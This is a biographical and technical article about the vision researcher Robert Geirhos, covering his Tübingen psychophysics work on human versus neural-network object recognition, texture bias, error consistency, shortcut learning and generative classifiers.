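# Robert Geirhos: from vision science in Tübingen to Google DeepMind

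## Education, posts and collaborators

Robert Geirhos is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind in Zürich. He studies how neural networks recognise what an image shows, and how closely their methods resemble people's. He trained in a human vision laboratory at the University of Tübingen in southern Germany, and became known for running that laboratory's kind of experiment on machines. His best-known publications are a 2019 paper that found that image classifiers at the time relied more on surface texture than on shape, and a 2020 article on "shortcut learning", in which a network learns a rule that works on familiar test data but fails when conditions change.

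On his personal website, Robert Geirhos gives the question behind this work as "Why do Deep Neural Networks see the world as they do?" He regards perception as inferring hypotheses about the world, which are usually fairly accurate. If so, one can ask which assumptions a network or a person relies on in making those inferences, and where the assumptions break down. He also expects the answers to be useful, because knowing why a network fails helps engineers build a more reliable one.

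### Why a vision laboratory took up image classifiers

Psychophysics is the experimental study of how measured changes in a stimulus change what a person perceives or reports. An experimenter might show someone photographs at lower and lower contrast, each for a fraction of a second, and ask what object was in them. After many trials the experimenter plots the share of correct answers against contrast. Psychophysicists call the resulting curve a psychometric function, and commonly write it as

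ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus, γ is the share of correct answers that pure guessing would produce, λ is the rate of mistakes on even the easiest trials, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The method requires only stimuli and answers, not access to the observer's brain, so it also works on a machine. The experimenter gives the network the same photographs and plots its curve on the same axes.

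A deep neural network (DNN) is a many-layered model that learns from data. Each unit computes a weighted sum of outputs from the previous layer and passes on a simple function of that sum. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the final layer's answers closer to the correct ones. The convolutional neural network (CNN), the kind that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Researchers trained and tested most classifiers of that decade on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its usual version has 1,000 categories and more than a million training images. In 2012 a CNN named AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and within a few years CNNs had surpassed the human accuracy measured on ImageNet.

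Vision scientists already had their own models, which Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) describe in a later review as very mixed. Some borrow filters from engineering, and others use information theory or Bayesian statistics. The new deep neural networks (DNNs) instead took in an ordinary photograph and named the object in it. A growing number of studies also reported that DNNs and the human visual system process objects in similar ways, which suggested that DNNs might be good models of human object recognition. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) started from that suggestion but pointed to clear differences between the two systems. Equal accuracy on clean photographs could not show whether DNNs were good models, but psychophysicists had long made stimuli harder in controlled steps to find out how a visual system works.

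According to the University of Tübingen's *Neural Information Processing* page, Felix Wichmann's group of that name combines psychophysical experiments with computational modelling, and comparing CNNs with human object recognition became one of its four lines of research, alongside early spatial vision, lightness perception and causality. The university and the neighbouring Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems also ran "Robust Vision", a joint research centre on the principles of biological and machine vision.

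### The Tübingen years

Geirhos's background is in cognitive science. His first publication, *An Automatized Heider-Simmel Story Generation Tool* (Butz, Geirhos and Kneissler, 2015), presented software for making short films of moving shapes and did not involve neural networks. The films were modelled on those of the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, who had shown that viewers readily attribute motives to the shapes.

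According to the University of Tübingen's *Alumni* page for Wichmann's group, Geirhos arrived in January 2016 for a three-month laboratory rotation. From April to August he wrote his bachelor's thesis there, "Object Recognition in Man and Deep Neural Networks", so he was working on his subject about two years before he began a doctorate. He was a student research assistant in the group from October 2016 to September 2017, during which the 2017 comparison paper came out with him as first author. After another short spell as an assistant in early 2018, he became a doctoral student in the group.

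Geirhos earned a BSc in cognitive science and an MSc with distinction in computer science, both at Tübingen. He also spent exchange semesters and research stays at the universities of Glasgow and Amsterdam, according to the biography for his talk *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*.

Geirhos did his doctorate under Wichmann in the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems (IMPRS-IS), a doctoral programme that the Max Planck Institute runs with the universities of Tübingen and Stuttgart. The thesis brings together six projects that share an approach. Most earlier work had compared the internal workings of humans and machines, for instance a network's activations with the firing of neurons. Geirhos compared their decisions because, as he writes in *To err is human?* (2022), "humans are affected by machine decisions, not by 'machine thoughts'".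 This is a psychophysicist's choice, and its limitation is that behaviour alone will not always distinguish two systems that give the same answers for different reasons.

Geirhos took his oral examination on 16 February 2022, according to the university's record of his thesis, *To err is human?*, and received the grade summa cum laude. He had already started as a postdoctoral researcher in November 2021, working jointly with Wichmann and Wieland Brendel, and stayed in that post until June 2022. A ten-page German summary of the thesis later appeared in *Ausgezeichnete Informatikdissertationen 2022*, a yearly volume of outstanding computer science dissertations.

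### The FAIR internship and data pruning

In 2021, while a doctoral student, Geirhos was a research intern at FAIR, the AI laboratory of the company now named Meta. He worked there with Ari Morcos and Surya Ganguli. The three wrote *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) with Ben Sorscher, the first author, and Shashank Shekhar. Unlike the rest of his early work, the paper has no human observers and no Tübingen co-authors.

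The paper is about how much a network gains from more training data. Error usually falls as a power law, meaning that with N training examples it is roughly proportional to N to the power −a, where a is small. If a were 0.1, halving the error would take about a thousand times as many examples, so much of the extra data would be nearly redundant. Sorscher and his co-authors showed mathematically, for a simple learner, that discarding the right examples can make error fall faster than any power law as the remaining set grows, in the best case exponentially. It is better to keep the hard examples when data is plentiful and the easy ones when it is scarce. The team then saw better-than-power-law gains when they trained networks on pruned versions of standard image collections, including ImageNet. Pruning this way requires ranking examples by difficulty, but most of the existing measures they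 tried did badly on ImageNet, and the best ones needed a label for every image and a lot of computation. They proposed a measure that needs no labels and less computation. It groups the images by similarity and counts an image as hard if it lies far from the centre of its group.

The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Geirhos lists the award on his website without naming the paper.

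### Google Brain and Google DeepMind

After his postdoc, Geirhos joined Google Brain's Toronto office. In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain with its other large AI laboratory, DeepMind, and he has worked at the combined Google DeepMind since then.

Moving to the larger organisation led to larger projects. His conference papers in Tübingen had at most seven authors, but in 2023 he was one of 42 authors on a paper that scaled the vision transformer, a newer design than the CNN, to 22 billion parameters.

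On 5 December 2023, Geirhos received that year's ELLIS PhD award, the main recognition of his doctoral work (University of Tübingen, 2023). ELLIS, a European network of AI research institutions, presented the award at its general assembly. It gives the award each year to one woman and one man, and any European dissertation in machine learning or a related field is eligible. The other winner was Pepa Atanasova of the University of Copenhagen, who works on explaining language models' decisions, and each received €2,500. ELLIS (2023) credited Geirhos with pioneering quantitative methods for comparing human and machine perception, and noted that the benchmarks from his thesis allow others to track the narrowing gap between the two.

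Geirhos now works in Zürich on video models, which generate video from a text prompt, often with a starting image. His website, with news up to October 2025, lists him there as a senior research scientist. The announcement of *Vision's LLM Moment* (2026), a talk scheduled for 18 August 2026 in Heidelberg, lists him as a staff research scientist in Zürich, one grade higher. His Google Research profile, *Robert Geirhos*, is out of date and still lists him as a research scientist in Toronto. The date of his move is not public.

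### Collaborators

Three people recur through the Tübingen period, and Geirhos named all three when he thanked his advisors and collaborators for the ELLIS award.

Wichmann contributed expertise in human vision and strict standards of measurement. Several of his students have written entire theses on the statistics of psychometric functions. Matthias Bethge holds a chair in computational neuroscience and machine learning at Tübingen and directs the Tübingen AI Center. He also helped to start ELLIS, according to Swiss Re's *Matthias Bethge* profile. His group invented neural style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another. Geirhos later used it to make the images for his texture experiments. Wieland Brendel took his doctorate in computational neuroscience in Paris and joined Bethge's group as a postdoc. By 2020 he was leading his own group on robust machine learning,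 and he is now at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. He was the closest of the three to engineering, and worked on how networks generalise and how to interpret them.

A count of co-authors on ML Anthology's *Geirhos, Robert* page, which lists 27 publications from 2018 to 2026, makes the change of circle visible:

| Co-author | Up to 2022 (12 publications) | From 2023 (15 publications) |
|---|---|---|
| Felix Wichmann | 8 | 1 |
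| Matthias Bethge | 7 | 0 |
| Wieland Brendel | 6 | 4 |
| Roland Zimmermann | 3 | 4 |
| Been Kim | 0 | 5 |
| Priyank Jaini | 0 | 2 |

The numbers are rough because the list counts workshop versions separately and omits the recent papers on video models and some journal articles, including the one on shortcut learning and the 2023 review with Wichmann. Still, eleven of the twelve early publications, all but the data-pruning paper, have at least one of the three senior Tübingen researchers as a co-author, compared with five of the fifteen from 2023 on.

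Students did much of the early work. Patricia Rubisch, second author of the 2019 texture paper, was a research assistant in Wichmann's group at the time, and Kristof Meding, who worked with Geirhos on comparing the errors of people and networks, was a fellow doctoral student there. The table includes one paper with Wichmann from after Geirhos's move to Google, a 2024 workshop paper whose first author, Jannis Ahlert, wrote his bachelor's thesis in the group that year.

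Zimmermann did his doctorate with Brendel and wrote with Geirhos about interpreting CNNs. He then also joined Google DeepMind, where he now works on AI safety, according to his MATS profile, *Roland Zimmermann*.

At Google, new collaborators brought Geirhos new subjects. Been Kim works on interpretability, the attempt to explain what goes on inside a network, and was already known for a method that tests whether a classifier uses a human concept such as stripes. She and Geirhos first published together in 2023, on whether a popular kind of explanatory image can be trusted, and have since written with John Hewitt about the words people use to describe AI systems. Priyank Jaini brought generative models, which produce images or video instead of labels. He and Geirhos first tested such models as classifiers and later turned to video. Both are co-authors of *Do Generative Video Models Understand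 Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026).

Thaddäus Wiedemer, the youngest of the group, followed a path much like Geirhos's. In 2025, while a doctoral student at IMPRS-IS under Brendel and Bethge, he interned with Geirhos and Jaini at the Toronto office. He is the first author of *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, the paper on which Geirhos based his Heidelberg talk, and says he has since joined Google DeepMind in Zürich.

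## Comparing people and neural networks on the same images

Geirhos built his thesis around behaviour because machines' decisions affect people and because engineers struggle to explain what a CNN does, even though they can read every weight and every pixel of its training data. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) pointed out that some methods for visualising a network's inner workings had proved misleading. A psychophysicist can instead test a network with images on which different ways of seeing would lead to different answers.

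### Degraded photographs

Comparing people and networks works only if both do the same task, and much of the effort in the early experiments went into making sure they did. For his 2017 comparison with colleagues, Geirhos ran the networks and collected the human data himself. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the work to twelve kinds of image degradation.

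The first difficulty was that many of ImageNet's labels are more specific than the words people normally use. Its 1,000 classes include over a hundred breeds of dog, but most people shown a German shepherd just say "dog". The team took everyday categories from another image collection, Microsoft COCO, and matched ImageNet's classes to them with WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. Sixteen categories were unambiguous and had enough images: dogs, cats, birds, bears, elephants, cars, trucks, boats, bicycles, airplanes, chairs, clocks, bottles, knives, ovens and keyboards.

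Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix the person's gaze, then the photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of random noise, known as a mask, for another 200. Then 16 icons appeared for 1.5 seconds, and the person clicked on one, guessing if unsure. The mask was used because the brain also sends signals backwards from later visual areas to earlier ones, whereas the networks in the study passed signals only forward. A short exposure and a mask limit this feedback but cannot remove it altogether.

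The networks had to choose from the same 16 categories. For each image, the team added up the probabilities that a network gave to the ImageNet classes in each category, ignored classes outside the 16 categories, and took the category with the highest total as the answer. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

Two of the twelve manipulations affected only colour. One removed it, and the other swapped colours for their opposites at the same brightness. Others lowered the contrast, blurred the image, kept only its fine detail, rotated it or added random noise to every pixel. Two altered the image's spatial frequencies, its coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. The last three used a program that creates "eidolons" by distorting local and global structure in controlled amounts. Most manipulations had seven or eight strengths, so the team could plot accuracy against signal strength,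 much as in a classical psychophysical experiment. Each experiment usually had five or six participants, who completed 82,880 trials in total across all the experiments.

The team compared people with three CNNs trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs: GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did slightly better at low contrast and with altered spatial frequencies, and much better with blur, pixel noise, rotation and eidolons. People also spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories even when the images were very poor, while the networks' answers were concentrated in a few. Under strong pixel noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost everything a bottle.

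To find out whether the networks only lacked training on distorted images, the team trained a separate ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, from scratch on each of several distortions. Each network was far more accurate than people on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person. Even a network trained on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise was only 11 to 14% accurate on the missing one, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise alone.

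People have a lifetime's experience of rain, snow and dim light, so comparing them with a network trained on clean photographs is not quite fair. Still, they had never practised on most of these exact distortions, and their results show that broad robustness is possible. The experiment could not show where this robustness comes from, and the team left open whether the networks lacked it because of their design, their training data or the training method. The team also did not measure human performance on salt-and-pepper noise, and made only informal comparisons.

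### Shape against texture

Researchers at the time had two conflicting accounts of how CNNs recognise objects. In the more common account, a CNN combines edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. But CNNs could still classify images with scrambled shapes, and Brendel and Bethge had built networks, named BagNets, that did well on ImageNet using only small patches of each image. These results suggested that texture might be enough to recognise objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which they presented at a conference in 2019.

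The team first removed texture by turning photographs into silhouettes and line drawings. The networks' accuracy fell far below people's, but this was hard to interpret because such images look very different from the training photographs. So they made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another and look more like photographs.

They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. All four networks in the study classified all of these correctly. They then combined the objects and textures in pairs using style transfer, in which a program adjusts an image's pixels until a trained network's responses match the content of the object photograph and the texture statistics of the other picture. This produced 1,280 images, five for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of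 categories. The analysis excluded the 80 images that paired a category with itself, since they contained no conflict, and used the remaining 1,200.

Ten people saw the images in the same kind of brief trial as before. The instructions did not mention shape or texture, and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. If the image was a cat with elephant skin, "cat" counted as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. Any other answer dropped out of the calculation:

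shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. The team told another ten people to ignore shape and report the texture, but a substantial share of those people's answers still matched the shape.

The team then tried to change the bias by changing the training data. They created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels put the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 10% of the stylized ones, which showed that local texture was no longer enough. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized images reached a shape bias of 81%. Although it hadn't been trained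 on any of the distortions from the 2018 experiment, it handled all of them except blur better than an ordinary ResNet-50 did.

The paper's subtitle makes the further claim that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". Training on both image sets, followed by more training on ordinary photographs, did raise ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 76.7% and improve object detection. But the results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 common corruptions, fit the claim badly. The network trained only on stylized images, despite its 81% shape bias, had a slightly higher error score than ordinary ResNet-50 (77.3 against 76.7). Training on a mixture of stylized and ordinary images lowered the score to 69.3.

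Later research suggests that variety in the training images explains the improved robustness better than shape bias does. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) concludes that stylized images help because they are a strong form of data augmentation, and that the increased shape bias is mostly a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that as shape bias rises, networks usually become more robust to changes of style and less robust to noise.

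### Which texture claim survives

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also challenged the main finding, raising three objections to the cue-conflict test. First, the "texture" in the images includes colour and bits of local shape. Second, it fills the background as well as the object, which matters because a CNN adds up evidence from the whole image. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. A control experiment in the original paper gives some support to the background objection. When the team filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was weaker, although the team considered these images harder to interpret.

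Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into squares and shuffling them, using a 3 × 3 grid for global shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people took part, choosing from written names instead of icons. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

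| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when small squares of the images were shuffled. Each square keeps its texture, so shuffling should have done little harm if the network relied mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

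Their comparison of cues was uneven, though. By their own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in the image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. When they smoothed the texture, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%, so texture still mattered more to the network than to people. In the original paper, Geirhos and colleagues wrote that ImageNet training had induced the bias, not that it was built into CNNs, and they used stylized images to show that training could change it.

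It therefore remains true that, on these conflicting images, standard ImageNet-trained CNNs mostly give the texture answer and people mostly give the shape answer. But the broader claim that such networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture does not hold up. Dependence on local detail, including small pieces of shape, fits both sets of results better. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Comparative Vision Science* page still lists the simpler claim, that the networks rely heavily on texture, among the group's findings.

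Shape bias is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model identifies either shape or texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that a model that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A network can therefore raise its score just by getting worse at texture. They also found that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image contained, and they object to limiting a network's answers to a few categories, since its real first choice may lie outside them. Without that limit, however, people and networks would no longer be choosing from the same answers.

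In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) built a test that a network cannot pass by ignoring texture. They generated pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it names both correctly. Training on stylized images greatly increased shape bias but hardly changed this score. The best models approached human scores, however, so not all neural networks fail the test.

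### Errors on the same images

Shape bias is a tendency across many images, so two observers can have the same shape bias and the same accuracy but get entirely different images wrong. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues took up the psychophysicist David Green's 1964 idea of "molecular psychophysics", that a good model should predict responses to individual stimuli, not just averages.

Their measure, error consistency, records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Let c_obs be the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If their accuracies are p1 and p2 and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

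c_exp = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

This is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and 1 means that both observers fail on exactly the same images. Suppose one observer is right on 90% of images and another on 80%. Then c_exp is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. If they agree on 80% of the images, κ is 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23, so their agreement is only modestly better than chance. Because their accuracies differ, they must disagree on at least 10% of the images, which limits κ to about 0.62.

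The team applied the measure mainly to data from the texture study. On the cue-conflict images, average consistency was as follows:

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

By this measure, CORnet-S behaved almost exactly like ResNet-50, an ordinary forward-only CNN. Unlike ResNet-50, CORnet-S has recurrent connections, which feed signals back into earlier steps of processing. Its designers modelled it on the primate visual system, and it led Brain-Score, a benchmark of how closely networks resemble the brain.

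The same pattern held across 16 standard CNNs, which agreed with one another more than people did on cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. More accurate networks were no closer to people on cue-conflict images or line drawings, but they were somewhat closer on silhouettes. Low consistency is good evidence that two observers work differently, but high consistency is weaker evidence that they work alike, because different methods can produce the same output, as two different sorting algorithms do.

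In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable these κ values are. Two of the co-authors, Meding and Wichmann, had helped devise the measure. The team resampled the human and network answers from a 2021 benchmark of 52 networks thousands of times and recalculated κ each time. The gap between people and networks remained, but many of the differences between individual networks were not statistically significant. The overall ranking stayed fairly stable, although every network's 95% confidence interval overlapped with those of its nearest neighbours in the ranking.

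They also showed that when two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other if it answered the rest independently. A difference in accuracy is enough to lower κ, and human–network pairs usually differ more in accuracy than human–human pairs. On the silhouettes in the 2020 study, for example, people averaged 75% and CNNs 54%. Some of the measured gap in κ may therefore come from the networks' lower accuracy.

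Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%. The cue-conflict experiment, with 1,280 trials, meets the first condition, but the line-drawing and silhouette experiments had only 160 each. The difference between 0.331 and 0.068 is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between AlexNet and CORnet-S is too small to rank them. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of visual grouping, adapts the measure by replacing the second observer with the share of ten people who were right about each image.

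### How comparisons go wrong

Even a reliable measurement can reflect the experiment's design more than the observers. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) wrote a checklist for such studies, *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. The team was also based largely in Tübingen and included Bethge and Brendel, but not Geirhos. They advise experimenters to isolate the mechanism they care about, match conditions for people and machines, and distinguish mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary. They also recommend testing whether results carry over to other conditions and guarding against seeing everything from a human point of view.

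Funke and colleagues give an example of how much it can matter to match the conditions for people and machines. Earlier researchers had cropped and shrunk photographs until people could only just recognise them. One further small reduction lowered people's accuracy by 0.71 on average and a machine's by only 0.14, which seemed to show that people used features that machines lacked. When Funke and colleagues chose the crops by testing a BagNet instead of people, the BagNet's accuracy dropped by 0.99.

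In another case, small networks had failed to learn to tell whether two shapes were the same, and researchers had suggested that the task needed feedback like the brain's. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections, to do it with 28,000 images, far fewer than the million used in the earlier study. The task therefore does not require feedback, though feedback may help.

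They also trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether an image contained a closed outline among stray lines. It was right 99.95% of the time, compared with about 88% for people. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the experimenters changed the thickness or colour of the lines, so the high score did not show that it had learned what "closed" means. A BagNet restricted to small patches also reached nearly 90%, mostly by detecting the loose ends of short lines, a clue the experimenters had left in the images by accident. ResNet-50 seems to have used some other clue, because it still did well on images where stray short lines made the loose ends unreliable.

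## Shortcut learning and the gap between human and machine vision

The BagNet that identified closed outlines by checking for loose line ends is an example of shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many of deep learning's known failures were cases of the same problem. The article, a perspective in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, contains only one small experiment. Its main contribution was to connect failures that researchers in vision, language, robotics and fairness had mostly studied separately.

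### How a shortcut passes the usual test

Researchers usually split one collection of images at random, train a network on one part and test it on the other. Geirhos and colleagues wanted them to add an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, in which the images differ systematically from the training data. They sorted decision rules by which of these hurdles each one clears:

| Kind of rule | Training images | New images of the same kind | OOD images |
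|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitted | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails |
| Intended | works | works | works |

The team trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A person would go by shape, but position and the number of white pixels also gave the right answer, because the moons were smaller and always in different places from the stars. The training images therefore gave the network no way to determine which rule the team intended. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the team changed the positions, so it had learned to classify the objects by position. The design of a network matters as well as its data, since a CNN applies the same filters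 at every position and could not have taken this shortcut.

The article's medical example is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then use the hospital's pneumonia rate to guess the diagnosis.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what people wanted the network to learn. Identifying one also depends on which out-of-distribution tests researchers have run. A network may pass them all and still rely on a shortcut that nobody has thought to look for.

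Psychologists who study animals face the same problem. In the article, Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. Rats see colour poorly, and these were using the smell of the paint instead. Wichmann heard the story from a colleague, so it is more an illustration than evidence. To avoid such mistakes, psychologists use Morgan's Canon, a rule from 1903 against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one will do. Geirhos and colleagues recommended the same caution before crediting a network with "object recognition" or "language understanding".

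They also wanted OOD tests to become routine. They thought a good test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined solution and be hard for most current models. A test therefore stops qualifying once most models do well on it. They also recommended trying handicapped systems, such as a program that answers questions about a film without seeing it. If such a system scores well, the test is not measuring the ability its name suggests.

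### The 2021 benchmark

For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and six co-authors tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of out-of-distribution images, with 85,120 human trials in all. Twelve of the sets came from the 2018 degradation study. In that study, different people had seen different images, so their errors couldn't be compared image by image. The team therefore collected new answers by showing the same images to several people. The other five sets were sketches, silhouettes, edge-only images, cue-conflict images and stylized photographs.

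The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, reversing the 2018 result. But people again saw each image for only 200 milliseconds and might have done better with more time.

Larger training sets made the biggest difference. The strongest networks were trained on between 14 million and 940 million images, compared with about one million in ImageNet. Ordinary CNNs trained on these larger sets beat a small vision transformer, a more powerful design, trained on ImageNet. The team had "mixed feelings" about this because adding data had helped more than the many design changes vision scientists had proposed.

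Other changes to training helped less. Most networks trained without labels did about as badly as ordinary ones. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to images with tiny changes designed to fool it, produced some of the highest shape biases in the study. But it made the networks more vulnerable to other distortions, and rotating images by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

The networks' errors still differed from people's. On the 12 sets where networks did better than people, the more accurate networks' errors were no more human-like than the others'. On the remaining five (sketches, silhouettes, edges, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were more accurate, and a network's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with them. Part of this split may arise because error consistency is sensitive to differences in accuracy, so a network's score rises as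 its accuracy approaches people's and falls as its accuracy moves above theirs.

Networks of very different designs tended to fail on the same images. The team suspected that they had learned the same shortcuts from the same data. If so, two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet, should agree less than two networks of different designs both trained on ImageNet. The team found evidence that this was true.

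All 52 networks tested in *Partial success* are now old. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) soon beat their record for shape bias, reporting 87% for its largest network, which is still below the 96% measured in people.

### Recognising images with an image generator

The networks in the 2021 study were discriminative, meaning that they take in an image and choose a label. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, worked in the other direction, with models built to produce an image from a description. Such a model can classify if one asks which description makes the image most probable. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the best label for an image x as

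ŷ = arg max_y p(x | y)

Two of the models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. They do not give this probability directly, but one can estimate it. The experimenter adds random noise to the test image and has the model remove it with the prompt "A bad photo of a dog", then does the same for "cat" and each of the other categories. The label whose reconstruction comes closest to the original wins. In practice the experimenter repeats this at many noise levels t and averages:

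ŷ = arg min_y E[ w_t ‖x − x̃(x_t, y, t)‖² ]

Here x_t is the noisy image, x̃ is the reconstruction, and the weight w_t gives more influence to lightly noised images. Stable Diffusion makes the comparison on a compressed version of the image. The third model, Parti, builds an image piece by piece and gives the probability directly.

Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, all within the range of individual people (92 to 99%). Imagen also came close to human accuracy across the 17 sets and had the highest error consistency with people of any model so far, although it wasn't trained to classify. All three models did much worse than people on rotated images, which they also struggled to generate on request. The method is too slow for practical use because it needs at least one reconstruction per label.

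In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that people see by inferring what probably caused the light reaching their eyes, which would require something like an internal generative model. If Imagen resembled people because it was a generative model, that would lend some support to Helmholtz's idea.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise used in diffusion training mattered, because it hides fine texture but leaves the overall shape visible. They trained and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 with similar noise. The network became more human-like in shape bias, which rose from 21% to 78%, but less so in accuracy on the 17 sets, which fell from 56% to 43%, and in error consistency with people, which fell from 0.21 to 0.18.

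In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), including Wichmann and Brendel, found a simpler explanation for Imagen's results. The version of Imagen that Jaini and colleagues tested accepts only 64 × 64 pixel images, so they had shrunk the test images from 224 × 224. Shrinking removes fine detail, much as blurring does. Engineers call this low-pass filtering because only coarse patterns pass through. Wolff and colleagues shrank or blurred the images for OpenCLIP, a discriminative network, without retraining it.

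| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| 22-billion-parameter vision transformer | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Just shrinking the images raised OpenCLIP's error consistency above Imagen's, and blurring them closed half the gap between Imagen and people. Almost all the other networks the team tested also became more human-like with some blur.

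Wolff and colleagues explain this with the contrast sensitivity function, a classic psychophysical measurement of how much contrast a person needs to see stripes of different widths. At an exposure of 200 milliseconds, people are much better at seeing coarse patterns than fine ones. A filter built from published measurements of this function raised OpenCLIP's error consistency to 0.365, almost as high as with the best blur. The earlier comparisons had therefore given networks fine detail that people could hardly use in the time they had, which accounted for part of the measured gap.

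The study shows that a network can score like a person without being a generator, but it does not fully explain the generators' results. Stable Diffusion received images of 512 × 512 pixels and Parti 256 × 256. Neither model's images were shrunk, yet both had a human-level shape bias. Their error consistency was unremarkable, at 0.26 and 0.23. The team also used the same benchmark to choose the best blur and to report its results, though the match with human contrast sensitivity makes a lucky fit less likely.

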